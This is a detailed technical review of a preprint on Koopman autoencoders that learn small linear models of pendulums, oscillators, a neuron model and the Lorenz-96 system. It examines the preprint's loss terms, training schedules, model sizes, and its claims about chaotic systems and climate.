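The chain-rule and latent-prediction terms emphasise different errors when the fit is imperfect, although perfect agreement in one implies perfect agreement in the other. Liu, Sholokhov and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training in *Physics-Informed Koopman Network*, using the heat equation, whose eigenvalues are known exactly. A network trained only with the chain-rule condition missed the slow modes, and one trained only on simulated recordings missed the fast ones. Slow modes contribute more to forecast errors because they last longer, while rates of change are more sensitive to fast modes. Training on both gave the most accurate eigenvalues. The chain-rule network also produced an eigenvalue with a real part of about 0.00005, a false growing mode of the kind the growth penalty targets.

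### How the latent space can collapse

If the encoder outputs a list of zeros for every window, the linear model predicts zeros and the encoder also produces zeros from the later measurements. The chain-rule and latent-prediction terms are then both exactly zero, although the model has learned nothing. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara, 2026) adds a reconstruction loss to prevent this, because a decoder that always receives the same input can return only one state.

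The reconstruction term prevents the latent variables from collapsing completely, but it doesn't stop them from shrinking. In any trained model, dividing the encoder's outputs by 100 and multiplying the decoder's inputs by 100 leaves every decoded forecast and the reconstruction error unchanged, because the step in between is linear. But the two latent terms are squared errors in latent units, so they fall by a factor of 10,000. Training can therefore lower the loss without improving the pendulum forecasts. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (2023) likewise warns that an encoder can satisfy the latent condition by producing arbitrarily small values.

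The fourth term measures forecast error in radians and radians per second, units that don't depend on the scale of the latent variables. Shrinking the latent variables still lowers the latent terms, but a poor forecast adds just as much to the loss through the fourth term however small those variables become, so training continues to improve the forecasts.

Another remedy is to divide the latent error by the size of the latent variables. Sakata and colleagues do something similar for a candidate eigenfunction g with eigenvalue λ over one time step. They divide the size of the difference between λg and the value of g one step later by the size of g. Making g smaller doesn't change this ratio. However, the ratio is still zero for a constant function with λ = 1, so they also need the reconstruction loss.

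The usefulness of the fourth term seems to vary. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* reports that a prediction loss made its models worse on the dynamical systems tested. Enyeart and Lin (2024), in *Loss Terms and Operator Forms of Koopman Autoencoders*, instead recommend basing training on the error in decoded forecasts. In their tests, the best term to add to this error depended on the system. All of the ten best pendulum models used reconstruction, and all of the ten best heat equation models used latent prediction instead.

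### The comparison with Physics-Informed Koopman Networks

Moore and colleagues tested their two additional terms, the state prediction and the growth penalty, in a simulation of a mass on a spring near a magnet. They started from a Physics-Informed Koopman Network, which in their version has the first three terms and no past measurements, and added one component at a time. They ran 25 trials of each variant, with five latent variables, using 700 noise-free recordings for training and 300 for testing. Forecasts covered 16 seconds in training and 20 seconds in testing.

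| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, chain rule and latent prediction | Poor forecasts, a shrinking latent space and false growing modes |
| The same with past measurements | Slightly better forecasts and stability |
| The same with state prediction | State forecast error about ten times lower than in the original variant, but typically still one growing mode per model |
| The same with the growth penalty | Best results, without the false growing modes |

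The tenfold improvement is consistent with the explanation based on the shrinking latent space. The original variant could lower its loss without forecasting well, and the state-prediction term prevented this.

The number of growing modes is less informative than the size of the positive eigenvalues, which the team also measured. This system comes to rest at one of two points, and the team's later model of it contains a static mode, with an eigenvalue close to zero, that distinguishes the two outcomes. If training gives this mode an eigenvalue of 0.001 instead of zero, the number of growing modes rises by one, although the mode grows by only 2 per cent in 20 seconds.

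The team added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the test doesn't show how well state prediction or the growth penalty would work without past measurements. Every variant included the chain-rule term, so its contribution remains unknown. Testing a model without it would have been useful, because it is the most awkward term to compute from noisy recordings.

The baseline also differs from the original network, which Liu and colleagues designed for systems whose equations are known. Their chain-rule term uses those equations to calculate the rates of change, so the network can train on randomly chosen states without any recordings. In one test on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, they added 80,000 such states to 1,024 simulated recordings. This made forecasts ten times more accurate for types of starting state that were missing from the recordings. The Duke method learns from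 recordings alone and works when the equations are unknown, so a comparison on recordings leaves out the original network's main advantage.

A harder baseline was also available in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics* (Lusch, Kutz and Brunton, 2018), whose network already combined losses for reconstruction, latent prediction over many steps and prediction in the measured variables. These three losses are now standard, according to *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026). The baseline network in *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) uses all three and a penalty on the matrix. The ablation shows that predicting the measured variables matters greatly for this system, but Moore and colleagues weren't the first to do this. A comparison with Lusch's network would have shown more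 directly what the other parts of their method contribute.

Penalties on eigenvalues also have a precedent. In *Eigenvalue Initialisation and Regularisation for Koopman Autoencoders*, Miller, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) penalise the sum of (|λ| − 1)², where λ is an eigenvalue over one time step. An eigenvalue of size above 1 means growth and one below 1 means decay, so the penalty discourages both. On its own, it reduced the cumulative test error by between 1 and 34 per cent on their four datasets. The Duke penalty applies only to growth, which suits systems with friction better because their modes decay.

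Neither penalty guarantees stability, because training can produce a small growth rate if that improves the fit. Some other methods restrict the form of the matrix so that growing modes are impossible. The growth penalty also has no effect on a false mode that decays or oscillates. Sakata and colleagues found eigenvalues with large errors in models trained on latent prediction for six chaotic systems, and an eigenvalue can have such an error even when its sign is correct.

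### Raising the weights gradually

The outcome depends heavily on the weights α₁ to α₄, which balance the five terms of the loss. At the start of training, the encoder's outputs are essentially random. If the latent terms have full weight from the beginning, the easiest way to reduce them may be to shrink those outputs before they carry any information. The team therefore trains each network on reconstruction alone for a few passes through the data, usually five, then phases in the other terms while keeping the weight on reconstruction at 1. Lusch and colleagues had also pretrained some of their networks on reconstruction, for five minutes, and found that this sped up training.

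The schedule for the weights comes from research on language. Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, studied networks that compress a sentence into latent variables and then reconstruct it word by word. One term of the loss pushes the latent variables toward a fixed probability distribution. When this term had its full weight from the start, it kept the latent variables uninformative, and the decoder learned to ignore them and rely on the preceding words. Raising the weight gradually from 0 to 1 helped, and the researchers found that repeating the increase several times worked better still.

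Moore and colleagues use the same formula. Let k be the position of a training iteration within its cycle, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The weight is

α = g(k) if k ≤ R, and α = 1 if k > R

where the function g rises from 0 to 1 and R is the share of the cycle that the rise takes. (The preprint describes R as the share spent at the maximum, but this contradicts its formula.) With 10,000 iterations, one cycle and R = 0.5, a weight rises for 5,000 iterations and then stays at 1. With four cycles it rises for 1,250 iterations, stays at 1 for another 1,250, drops to 0 and starts again. Training always ends with every weight at 1.

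### Lengthening the forecast during training

The discount factor γ follows a similar schedule, but for a different purpose. Step j of a training forecast has the weight γ^(j−1). At step 26, the weight is about 0.07 for γ = 0.9 and 0.78 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the model is in effect learning to forecast only the next few steps, while at γ = 1 all steps count equally. Raising γ during training therefore lengthens the forecast that the model has to get right. This approach is called curriculum learning because easy tasks come before hard ones.

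Long forecasts are difficult to learn at the start of training. A model may have found the right amplitude for a steady oscillation but not yet its exact frequency. After enough swings, its prediction is as likely to be out of phase as in phase. Its average squared error is then twice that of a flat line, so training on distant steps would favour a model that predicts no motion. Enyeart and Lin propose discounting errors at distant steps to keep models from getting stuck on a steady state. Over short forecasts, the phase error is still small, and reducing it moves the frequency toward the correct value.

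Moore and colleagues illustrate the effect with three models of a pendulum. The first, trained on short forecasts with γ fixed at 1, was accurate until slightly beyond the training horizon and then deteriorated. The second, trained on long forecasts, also with a fixed γ, fitted the training horizon better but made physically unrealistic predictions beyond it. The third, trained on long forecasts with a varying γ, stayed accurate well past the horizon. The team concludes that researchers should select models by testing them on longer forecasts than those used in training, since a model can predict well for many steps and still fail soon afterwards.

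How γ rises also matters. The sum of the weights shows how many fully weighted steps the discounted forecast is equivalent to. For a long forecast, this sum is close to 1/(1 − γ), so it is 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. The next table compares a linear rise with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near the top, for a forecast of 400 steps. The sigmoid is a logistic curve with a steepness of 10, stretched to run exactly from 0 to 1. Other curves would give somewhat different numbers.

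| Share of the rise completed | γ, linear | Effective steps | γ, sigmoid | Effective steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 5 | 0.959 | 24 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 10 | 0.989 | 86 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 20 | 0.996 | 190 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 98 | 0.9993 | 348 |
| 100% | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

With the linear schedule, the effective forecast grows fortyfold in the last tenth of the rise, and most of that growth comes in the last hundredth. If the rise takes 5,000 iterations, the forecast goes from 98 steps to 400 in about 50 iterations. The sigmoid schedule passes through the same range much more slowly.

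In a sample run with a linear schedule, the losses jumped around iteration 5,000, when γ reached 1. The preprint attributes this to exploding gradients, in which the corrections to the network's weights become so large that they undo earlier learning. The main experiments therefore use a sigmoid schedule instead. For especially long forecasts, the team also increases the time between predicted steps to keep T from becoming too large. This is easy to do because the matrix exponential works for any interval.

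### How much does annealing help?

To test the schedules, which the preprint calls annealing, the team trained models of the Duffing oscillator, the ball in two valleys. The data were noise-free, with 350 recordings for training and 150 for testing, and each model had five latent variables. Training forecasts covered 400 steps, or 20 seconds, and test forecasts 600 steps, or 30 seconds. Each of three strategies had 25 trials:

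- a single sigmoid rise, with the length of the rise varying between trials
- repeated sigmoid rises, with the number of cycles varying
- random search, which drew fixed values for the weights α₁ to α₄ (between 0.01 and 1) and for γ (between 0.9 and 1)

Both annealing strategies reduced forecast errors in the latent and measured variables by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with random search. Reconstruction and the chain-rule condition got little or no worse. The single rise did slightly better than the repeated rises, and the team used it for its main models.

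This result shows that the schedule is far better than drawing fixed values from those ranges, but not that the gain comes from raising γ gradually. The draws for γ were uniform, so half were below 0.95, which gives all 400 steps of a forecast less combined weight than 20 steps, or one second, at full weight. Nine in ten were below 0.99, equivalent to less than five seconds at full weight. Only about two or three of the 25 random trials would have exceeded that, yet the test forecasts ran for 30 seconds. Every annealed model, by contrast, finished training with all 400 steps at full weight.

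A baseline with γ fixed at 1 from the start would separate the two explanations. In the pendulum illustration, a long forecast with a fixed discount factor led to overfitting, which supports a gradual rise, but the illustration compares only three individual models. Enyeart and Lin didn't vary the discount during training, so their broad comparison is of limited help. They found that a fixed discount did about as well as full weighting on most systems, and they recommend it only when early training goes poorly.

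The random-search models used the team's own loss function, so the gain over them doesn't measure an improvement over any published method. Moore and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an improvement over the fixed-horizon approaches of earlier work. Annealing still needs tuning, because someone has to choose how long each rise lasts. It does seem to make the result less sensitive to that choice, since 25 trials with varying schedules did well as a group.

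### Data and hardware

The preprint lists the recordings for each system. The number of recorded states, in the last column, is the number of recordings times their length, divided by the sampling interval.

| System | Recordings | Length of each | Recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 400 | 45 s | 360,000 |
| Duffing oscillator | 600 | 50 s | 600,000 |
| Single pendulum | 800 | 40 s | 640,000 |
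| Mass on a spring near a magnet | 800 | 40 s | 800,000 |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, chaotic version | 1,250 | 20 s | 1,250,000 |
| Magnetic pendulum (laboratory) | 900 | 10 s | 450,000 |
| Double pendulum (laboratory) | 795 | 26 s | about 1,030,000 |

Simulated recordings are very easy to produce, but the magnetic pendulum required 900 recordings and two and a half hours of motion, and the double pendulum required nearly six hours. The team collected these data with a motor and controller. This is practical for a tabletop pendulum, but few hospitals or power companies could start their systems from 900 different states. Moore and colleagues name data efficiency as an area for improvement.

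The choice of starting states matters as well as their number. Friction reduces the simulated pendulum's small swings to about 14 per cent of their starting size after 20 seconds, so the second half of each 40-second recording shows only slight motion. For systems with friction, the team therefore drew starting states from a distribution chosen to avoid too many low-energy recordings. It also balanced the data for the mass near the magnet so that equal numbers of recordings ended at each resting point. Balancing the data this way for an unfamiliar system would require knowing its resting points beforehand, which the method is supposed to reveal.

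Lusch and colleagues used a similar amount of data for their frictionless pendulum but divided it into more and shorter recordings. Their training set had 15,000 recordings of 51 states each, or 765,000 states, and each recording covered only about a sixth of a small swing. The Duke recordings cover about 20 small swings each, which allows long training forecasts and, in a laboratory, would require fewer releases of the pendulum.

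Each experiment ran on modest hardware, either an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming, or an RTX A6000, a workstation card. After the initial reconstruction phase, training took 100 to 200 passes through the data. But each run produces only one model, and the researchers had to try several numbers of latent variables for each system and search for good settings. The ablation alone took 100 training runs, and the annealing test took 75.

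The preprint's tables give learning rates, batch sizes and the number of passes, but not training times or the number and width of the layers in the encoder and decoder. Lusch and colleagues report that their pendulum model's encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers of 80 units, and that training took six hours on an Nvidia K80, an older card. Without the layer counts and widths, readers can't rebuild the Duke networks from the tables or tell how much the encoder and decoder contribute compared with the small matrix between them.

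## How many equations each system needed and how well they forecast

The matrix G has one row for each latent variable, so the model has as many linear equations as latent variables. Training adjusts the entries of G but not its size, so Moore and colleagues trained models of different sizes and compared their forecast errors on validation data. They kept the smallest size that did not make the forecasts significantly worse. They call this a brute-force search and suggest automatic selection of the size as future work.

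The preprint doesn't define "significantly", so choosing the number of latent variables involves judgement. For the single pendulum, a fourth variable reduced the error slightly further, but the team stayed with three because the error was already very small. The team also found that the four-variable models had extra modes that were probably false.

### Too few variables and too many

For three systems the preprint describes models of other sizes:

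| System | Smaller model | Chosen size | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 variables: misses the change of frequency as the swings narrow | 3 | 4 variables: slightly lower error, extra modes |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 variables: misses the approach to the limit cycle | 3 | 4 variables: accurate, but with an unstructured extra mode |
| Duffing oscillator | 4 variables: misses the small oscillations within a valley | 6 | not described |

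The two-variable Van der Pol model fails because it needs both variables to represent the steady oscillation. These latent variables circle the origin at a constant speed and distance, which gives the circuit's position on its cycle. Neither decays, so describing the circuit's approach to the cycle requires a third variable that does, like w in the hand-made limit-cycle example.

A pendulum with this kind of friction has an exact linear description in two variables, even though its wide swings take longer than its narrow ones and a pair of latent variables has a single frequency. This follows from a classical theorem of Henri Poincaré, which mathematicians have since extended to the whole basin of attraction. The description allows for the slower wide swings by starting them further back in the latent cycle. The latent variables then move through their cycle faster than the pendulum does,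 and the two come into step as the swing narrows. For a pendulum released from 90 degrees, the necessary shift is roughly 2.4 radians, or 38 per cent of a cycle. The shift grows without limit as the starting point approaches the upright position.

The two-variable pendulum models failed at a task that is possible in principle but evidently hard to learn. The search finds the smallest model size that works with a particular network and set of recordings, so a smaller exact model may still exist.

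### The nine systems

Only the magnetic pendulum and the double pendulum are laboratory systems. The other seven are simulations, four of which need a short introduction.

The Van der Pol oscillator is an electrical circuit from the 1920s that amplifies weak oscillations and damps strong ones, so it settles into a limit cycle. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952, describes how a nerve cell fires. Its four variables are the voltage across the cell membrane and three probabilities that describe the state of the sodium and potassium channels.

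The nested limit cycles are an artificial example with circular orbits of radius 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The preprint calls all three attractors, but under its equation the middle one repels nearby points. Those that start just inside it drift to the smallest circle, and those just outside drift to the largest.

The Lorenz-96 model follows a single atmospheric quantity at 40 points around a circle of latitude. At point i, the quantity xᵢ obeys

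dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

The product moves the quantity around the circle, the −xᵢ term damps it and F is a constant outside forcing. The team ran the model with F = 2.75, which gives periodic motion, and with F = 8, which gives chaos. It therefore appears twice in this table:

| System | Long-term behaviour | State variables | Latent variables | Recordings | Forecast length in training / validation |
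|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | One resting point | 2 | 3 | 800 | 20 / 22.5 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | Limit cycle | 2 | 3 | 400 | 20 / 24 s |
| Nested limit cycles | Two attracting cycles | 2 | 3 | 600 | 20 / 24 s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | Limit cycle | 4 | 3 | 500 | 18 / 22 ms |
| Lorenz-96, F = 2.75 | Limit cycle | 40 | 14 | 400 | 11 / 13.5 time units |
| Duffing oscillator | Two resting points | 2 | 6 | 600 | 20 / 25 s |
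| Mass on a spring near a magnet | Two resting points | 2 | 6 | 800 | 16 / 20 s |
| Magnetic pendulum (laboratory) | Several resting points | 2 | 6 | 900 | 6 / 6.6 s |
| Double pendulum (laboratory) | Chaotic while swinging widely | 4 | not stated | 795 | 3 / 3.6 s |
| Lorenz-96, F = 8 | Chaotic | 40 | not stated | 1,250 | 0.8 / 0.8 time units |

(As with the neuron's input window, its times here are in milliseconds.)

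In six of the nine systems, the linear model has more variables than the original description, as is usual for linear models. It has fewer only for the neuron and the periodic weather model.

### How good are the forecasts?

The preprint plots forecast errors and compares sample forecasts with the true motion. For the systems with limit cycles, the forecasts followed both the approach to the cycle and the cycle itself. For the Duffing oscillator, the team started two forecasts from nearby high-energy states, and the model correctly predicted that they would end up in opposite valleys after crossing the hill several times. For the mass near the magnet, the model reproduced the sudden jumps in speed when the magnets come close together.

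The pendulum's validation forecasts cover about 11 small swings, the Duffing oscillator's cover between five and six small oscillations in a valley, and the nested limit cycles' cover almost four turns. These forecasts are long enough that errors in frequency would be visible, especially for the pendulum.

For systems with friction, however, the later part of a forecast is the easiest. Small oscillations of the Duffing oscillator shrink to about 8 per cent of their original size in ten seconds and to 0.2 per cent in 25. A model that has found the right resting point therefore has little left to predict, and this easy stretch lowers the average error of the whole forecast. A more demanding test would measure the error during the first few oscillations and the share of test recordings for which the model picks the right resting point, but the preprint's text gives neither figure.

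The magnetic pendulum is the most informative of these tests because its data come from a real apparatus, with measurement noise and friction that nobody had to model. Six latent variables were enough there too, and the sample forecasts matched recordings that ended at each of the resting points. The team notes that the Duffing oscillator, the mass near the magnet and the magnetic pendulum behave alike and all needed six variables, and suggests that the number of latent variables might be a way to compare systems. The exact number calls for caution, though, because the ordinary pendulum took three latent variables even though its state has only two.

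### Are Hodgkin and Huxley's four variables redundant?

For the neuron, the error stopped falling at three latent variables, one fewer than in the original equations. Moore and colleagues write that this suggests redundancy in Hodgkin and Huxley's choice of variables.

The result supports a narrower conclusion, because three variables would be expected for almost any system that settles quickly into a single rhythm, however many its full behaviour requires. All the simulations used the same constant input current, 10 microamperes per square centimetre, at which the model neuron fires repeatedly and soon approaches the same limit cycle from any starting state. Two latent variables can track the phase of a limit cycle in a system of any size, and a third can describe the slowest part of the approach. Faster parts of the approach die out early and add little to the average error.

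Hodgkin and Huxley needed their four equations to describe more than one rhythm, because the current in a living nerve changes. The equations also cover a cell at rest, a single spike after a brief pulse, and the response to a current that switches off halfway through. The Duke model has no input for the current, so it can't represent these changes. To show that a fourth variable is redundant, researchers would have to vary the current in both training and testing and check whether three still suffice.

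Earlier work had already suggested that some purposes require fewer than four variables. The FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplification of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, reproduce repeated firing with two, but they are nonlinear and leave out much of the physiological detail. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, each of the three probabilities corresponds to a part of the membrane on which a drug or a mutation can act, and a learned mixture of all four variables loses that connection.

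### Were earlier models more than ten times larger?

Duke Pratt School of Engineering states that the new models were in many cases more than ten times smaller than those of previous machine-learning approaches. The preprint makes a similar claim and supports it with earlier models of two systems:

| System | Earlier model | Duke model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 21 variables | 6 | 3.5 |
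| Duffing oscillator | 100 | 6 | 17 |
| Duffing oscillator | 1,000 | 6 | 167 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 28 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 3 | 33 |

Three of the six ratios exceed ten. This count holds for both sets of figures the preprint gives for the Van der Pol oscillator, which are 20, 28 and 100 in the introduction and 100, 28 and 28 in the results section. The preprint cites no earlier linear models for comparison with the other seven systems.

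The ratios also compare models built for different purposes. Peitz, Otto and Rowley built the 21-variable model in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control using Interpolated Koopman Generators* (2020) to steer a Duffing oscillator with an adjustable outside force. The Duke model doesn't include such a force. Their variables were the 21 products of powers of position and velocity up to degree five. They fitted the model to rates of change calculated from the known equation at 100 random states, using forces of −1 and +1 at each state. The model was accurate for about one second from most starting states. A controller of this kind can use such short forecasts because it measures the system again and makes a new plan every fraction of a second.

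The Duke model forecasts much further ahead, but its training data contained 600,000 recorded states. It also has an encoder and a decoder, which a count of latent variables leaves out, whereas Peitz and colleagues read the position and speed directly from their list of variables. The encoder and decoder in the pendulum model of Lusch and colleagues together contain nearly 14,000 adjustable numbers, which suggests how large Duke's may be. The matrix for Peitz and colleagues' 21 variables has only 441 entries, and the matrix for Duke's six has 36. The 21-variable model may well be the smaller of the two in total size.

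The 100-variable Duffing model is a better match. Takeishi, Kawahara and Yairi (2017), in *Learning Koopman Invariant Subspaces for Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, studied the same equation with the same friction, using 1,000 simulated recordings. Like the Duke team, they trained an encoder and a decoder on windows of past measurements. But they set the number of variables by hand, choosing 4, 10 and 16 in their other experiments, and did not look for the smallest number that would work. They wanted to find the Duffing oscillator's eigenvalues and map its two basins, and they report no long forecasts for it. Their result shows that 100 variables were enough for that purpose, but not that their method required 100. Training their network with six variables on the Duke recordings would have shown whether it needed more.

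Small learned models existed before the Duke study. In 2018, Lusch and colleagues described a frictionless pendulum with two latent variables. They also modelled a simplified fluid flow past a cylinder, using two latent variables for motion on the curved surface that contains the flow's limit cycle and three for states that start off that surface. The Duke preprint cites their paper among methods that still struggle to find low-dimensional models of simple systems, which seems inconsistent with these results.

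Lusch and colleagues handled the frictionless pendulum's continuous range of frequencies by adding a third network, which adjusts the eigenvalues based on how far the latent variables are from the origin. They suspected that earlier networks had needed so many variables because those networks approximated the changing frequency with a long series of fixed ones. Adding the third network keeps the model small, but a single constant matrix no longer describes the whole system. The Duke pendulum has friction, so its model can use the same matrix for every state.

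Their forecasts were also shorter, since even the longest recordings of the fluid flow covered only about one cycle, and those of the pendulum much less. The Duke study improves on this work with longer forecasts, a constant matrix and systems with several resting points, but the number of variables is about the same.

### Chaotic systems

The method's results are weakest for the double pendulum and the strongly forced weather model. In a chaotic system, motions that start from almost the same state separate exponentially. If δ(t) is the small distance between two of them,

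δ(t) ≈ e^(λt) δ(0)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of separation. The formula holds until the distance becomes comparable to the whole range of the motion. The Lyapunov time, which *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) defines as 1/λ, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The Duke team tested its method on the Lorenz-96 model with 40 variables and F = 8. For these settings, *Combining data assimilation and machine learning to emulate a dynamical model* (2020) gives a Lyapunov exponent of λ ≈ 1.67, so the Lyapunov time is about 0.6 time units. The team trained and validated its model on forecasts of 0.8 units, or 1.3 Lyapunov times, during which a small initial error grows less than fourfold.

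This is a short forecast even for a chaotic system. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (2024) gives the time before an initial error δ₀ exceeds a tolerance ε as roughly ln(ε/δ₀)/λ. If the initial error is one hundredth of the tolerance, a perfect model of Lorenz-96 could forecast for about 2.8 time units. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would add only 1.4. Forecasting past the Lyapunov time is not unusual. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) describes a learned model that did so for Lorenz's earlier three-variable system.

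For the double pendulum, the method took almost 2 seconds of data as input and forecast the next 3 seconds in training and 3.6 seconds in validation. The preprint gives no Lyapunov exponent for the apparatus, so readers cannot tell how demanding these forecasts were.

### Why a linear model struggles with chaos

If no latent mode grows, as the training penalty encourages, the distance between two sets of latent variables always stays within a fixed multiple of its starting value. The linear equations therefore can't produce exponential separation, so the encoder and decoder have to produce it by magnifying small differences between states. In the Lorenz-96 model, a forecast of 0.8 time units needs a magnification of only about four, but a forecast of ten time units would need about 18 million, far beyond the precision of any measurement. A growing latent mode would separate nearby states,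 but it would also make every forecast grow without bound.

Brunton and colleagues also concluded, from their work on the three-variable Lorenz system, that no linear model, however detailed, captures the unpredictability of chaos. The outside force in their own model has to come from new measurements as the motion unfolds, so the model can't forecast without them. When they shuffled the force in time but kept its overall statistics, the model no longer behaved like the Lorenz system.

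Chaos also makes it hard to find the right number of latent variables. When a few frequencies dominate, the error levels off once the model includes them, but a chaotic attractor has a continuous range of frequencies, which no finite number of variables can cover. Moore and colleagues found little correlation between the error and the number of variables for the double pendulum, which they attribute to its frequency spectrum. They don't report the number they chose for either chaotic system.

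The continuous spectrum may only partly explain the flat error curve. The simulated double pendulum has friction, so it eventually hangs still. Its chaos is therefore temporary, and its long-term behaviour is as simple as a single pendulum's. In theory, a few eigenfunctions could describe it exactly too, but they would be so convoluted at high energies that no network could learn them from 795 recordings. The curve could also be flat because the forecasts were too short for additional variables to matter. Repeating the test with longer forecasts would help distinguish these explanations.

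### Forecasting the statistics instead

Exact forecasts of chaotic systems soon fail, so many researchers try to reproduce the systems' long-run statistics, such as how often each temperature occurs over many years. *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a linear latent model. One matrix describes the approach to the attractor, during which differences between states shrink, and another describes motion on the attractor. The second matrix is unitary, meaning it rotates the latent variables without changing their overall length, so the motion neither dies out nor grows without limit. In the paper's tests on the Lorenz systems and on fluid equations, the model's forecasts and statistics were both more accurate than those of two leading neural-network methods.

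The Duke model has no such provision. Its decaying modes vanish, so a long forecast retains only the steady and oscillating ones. With a finite number of these, the forecast settles into a fixed state or a regular combination of oscillations, unlike a chaotic system.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has taken a different route and kept the equations nonlinear. Its method appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, as reported by Chandler, in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*. It addresses a common failure in which a learned model fits the data for a while and then produces values that grow without limit. The group's 2024 preprint explains the mechanism. One neural network predicts the rates of change, f̂(x). Alongside it, the training fits an energy-like function V(x) and a level c, and a final layer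 adjusts the rates so that they always satisfy

dV/dt + V − c ≤ 0

V must fall wherever it is above c, so every forecast is drawn into the region where V is at most c. The layer changes the predicted rates only if they don't already meet this condition, and then only as much as needed to meet it.

For example, take one variable with V = x² and c = 1. At x = 2, V is 4 and its slope is also 4. If the network predicts that x rises at a rate of 1, then dV/dt + V − c = 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, which violates the condition. The layer changes the rate to −0.75, which brings the sum to −3 + 4 − 1 = 0. Inside the region, the motion can remain as chaotic as needed to fit the data.

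Tang and colleagues tested this on a five-variable version of Lorenz-96 with F = 8, training on only four recordings of 500 steps. They then ran the model for 50,000 steps, or 500 time units. Its output stayed bounded and reproduced the distribution of energy across frequencies, while the output of an ordinary neural network of the same design grew without bound. They got the same result with an eight-variable approximation of a chaotic flow equation. *ECO* (2025) applies the idea to networks that learn how entire fields evolve.

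These 500 time units aren't comparable with the Duke model's 0.8, because the MIT group doesn't try to match the exact state for that long. A linear model stays bounded automatically when none of its modes grows, so boundedness alone isn't much of an achievement for it. Staying both bounded and chaotic is harder, and nonlinear equations have the advantage there.

### Thousands of variables, and the climate

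The largest system in the preprint has 40 variables, although the university's announcement describes an AI that can untangle nonlinear systems with "hundreds, if not thousands, of variables". The announcement uses the same phrase for the number of equations that linear models of complex systems usually require. This use fits the evidence better, because the 1,000-variable model in the preprint's comparison describes a Duffing oscillator, whose state is two numbers. For the periodic weather model, the encoder receives about 800 numbers at once, but these are values of the same 40 quantities at 20 successive moments.

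The announcement also lists "models used for climate science" among the applications. Only Lorenz-96 could fit that description, and *On a joint simultaneous learning of relevant feature subsets and subspaces* (2026) calls it a "toy model" of the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz devised it to study how far ahead weather is predictable, and it is widely used to test forecasting methods because it takes little computing power. It has no oceans, seasons, land or greenhouse gases. A caption in the announcement refers to a graph of "recorded temperatures" around the globe, but the preprint's only data for a circle of latitude are simulated, and its equations don't specify which atmospheric quantity they represent.

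In this toy model, the reduction from 40 variables to 14 applies only to the weakly forced version, whose motion repeats. Real weather doesn't repeat, so it is closer to the chaotic version with F = 8, for which the preprint reports no reduction in size and forecasts that last little longer than one Lyapunov time.

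## Reading oscillation, decay and stability from the learned equations

A latent variable on its own usually has no simple meaning, because the encoder can mix several kinds of motion in it. Splitting G into modes undoes the mixing. Take a row of weights w for which wG = μw (a left eigenvector of G). The weighted sum φ = w·z then satisfies

dφ/dt = w·Gz = μ w·z = μφ

so φ changes at the single rate μ. Since the encoder computes z from the measurements, φ is a function of the measurements too. It is the model's estimate of a Koopman eigenfunction, and a model with three latent variables generally has three of them.

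As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that training produced these equations:

z₁′ = −0.1 z₁ − 3 z₂

z₂′ = 3 z₁ − 0.1 z₂

z₃′ = −0.2 z₃

The combination z₁ + i z₂ has the eigenvalue −0.1 + 3i. A full cycle therefore takes 2π/3, or about 2.1, seconds. The amplitude falls by about 19 per cent per cycle and reaches 37 per cent of its initial value after 1/0.1 = 10 seconds. The combination z₁ − i z₂ has the eigenvalue −0.1 − 3i and describes the same oscillation, which is why such eigenvalues come in pairs. z₃ doesn't oscillate and falls to 37 per cent of its initial value in five seconds.

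A learned G is rarely this tidy. Its entries change if another training run mixes the same latent variables differently, but its eigenvalues stay the same, so they are what is worth interpreting.

### Systems with one attractor

For the single pendulum, Moore and colleagues found a pair of oscillating modes and one mode that decays without oscillating. The eigenvalues of all three have negative real parts. The magnitude of the pair's eigenfunction, |φ|, is smallest where the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, so the model located the resting point from the recordings alone. The non-oscillating mode decays toward the same point, but faster.

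These values can be checked against the pendulum's equations. Mauroy and Mezić (2014) prove in *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator* that the basic eigenfunctions around an attracting equilibrium have the same eigenvalues as the linear equations for small motions there. For this pendulum, those eigenvalues are −0.1 ± 3.13i. Multiplying the pair's two eigenfunctions gives another eigenfunction, |φ|², which doesn't oscillate and has the eigenvalue −0.2.

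The learned third mode is probably an approximation of this product. If so, it is genuine but adds no information about the state. It may still help the decoder, which needs the swing's amplitude to calculate how far the pendulum lags behind the latent cycle. The preprint plots the learned eigenvalues but doesn't compare them in the text with −0.1 ± 3.13i and −0.2, which would have been an easy test of accuracy.

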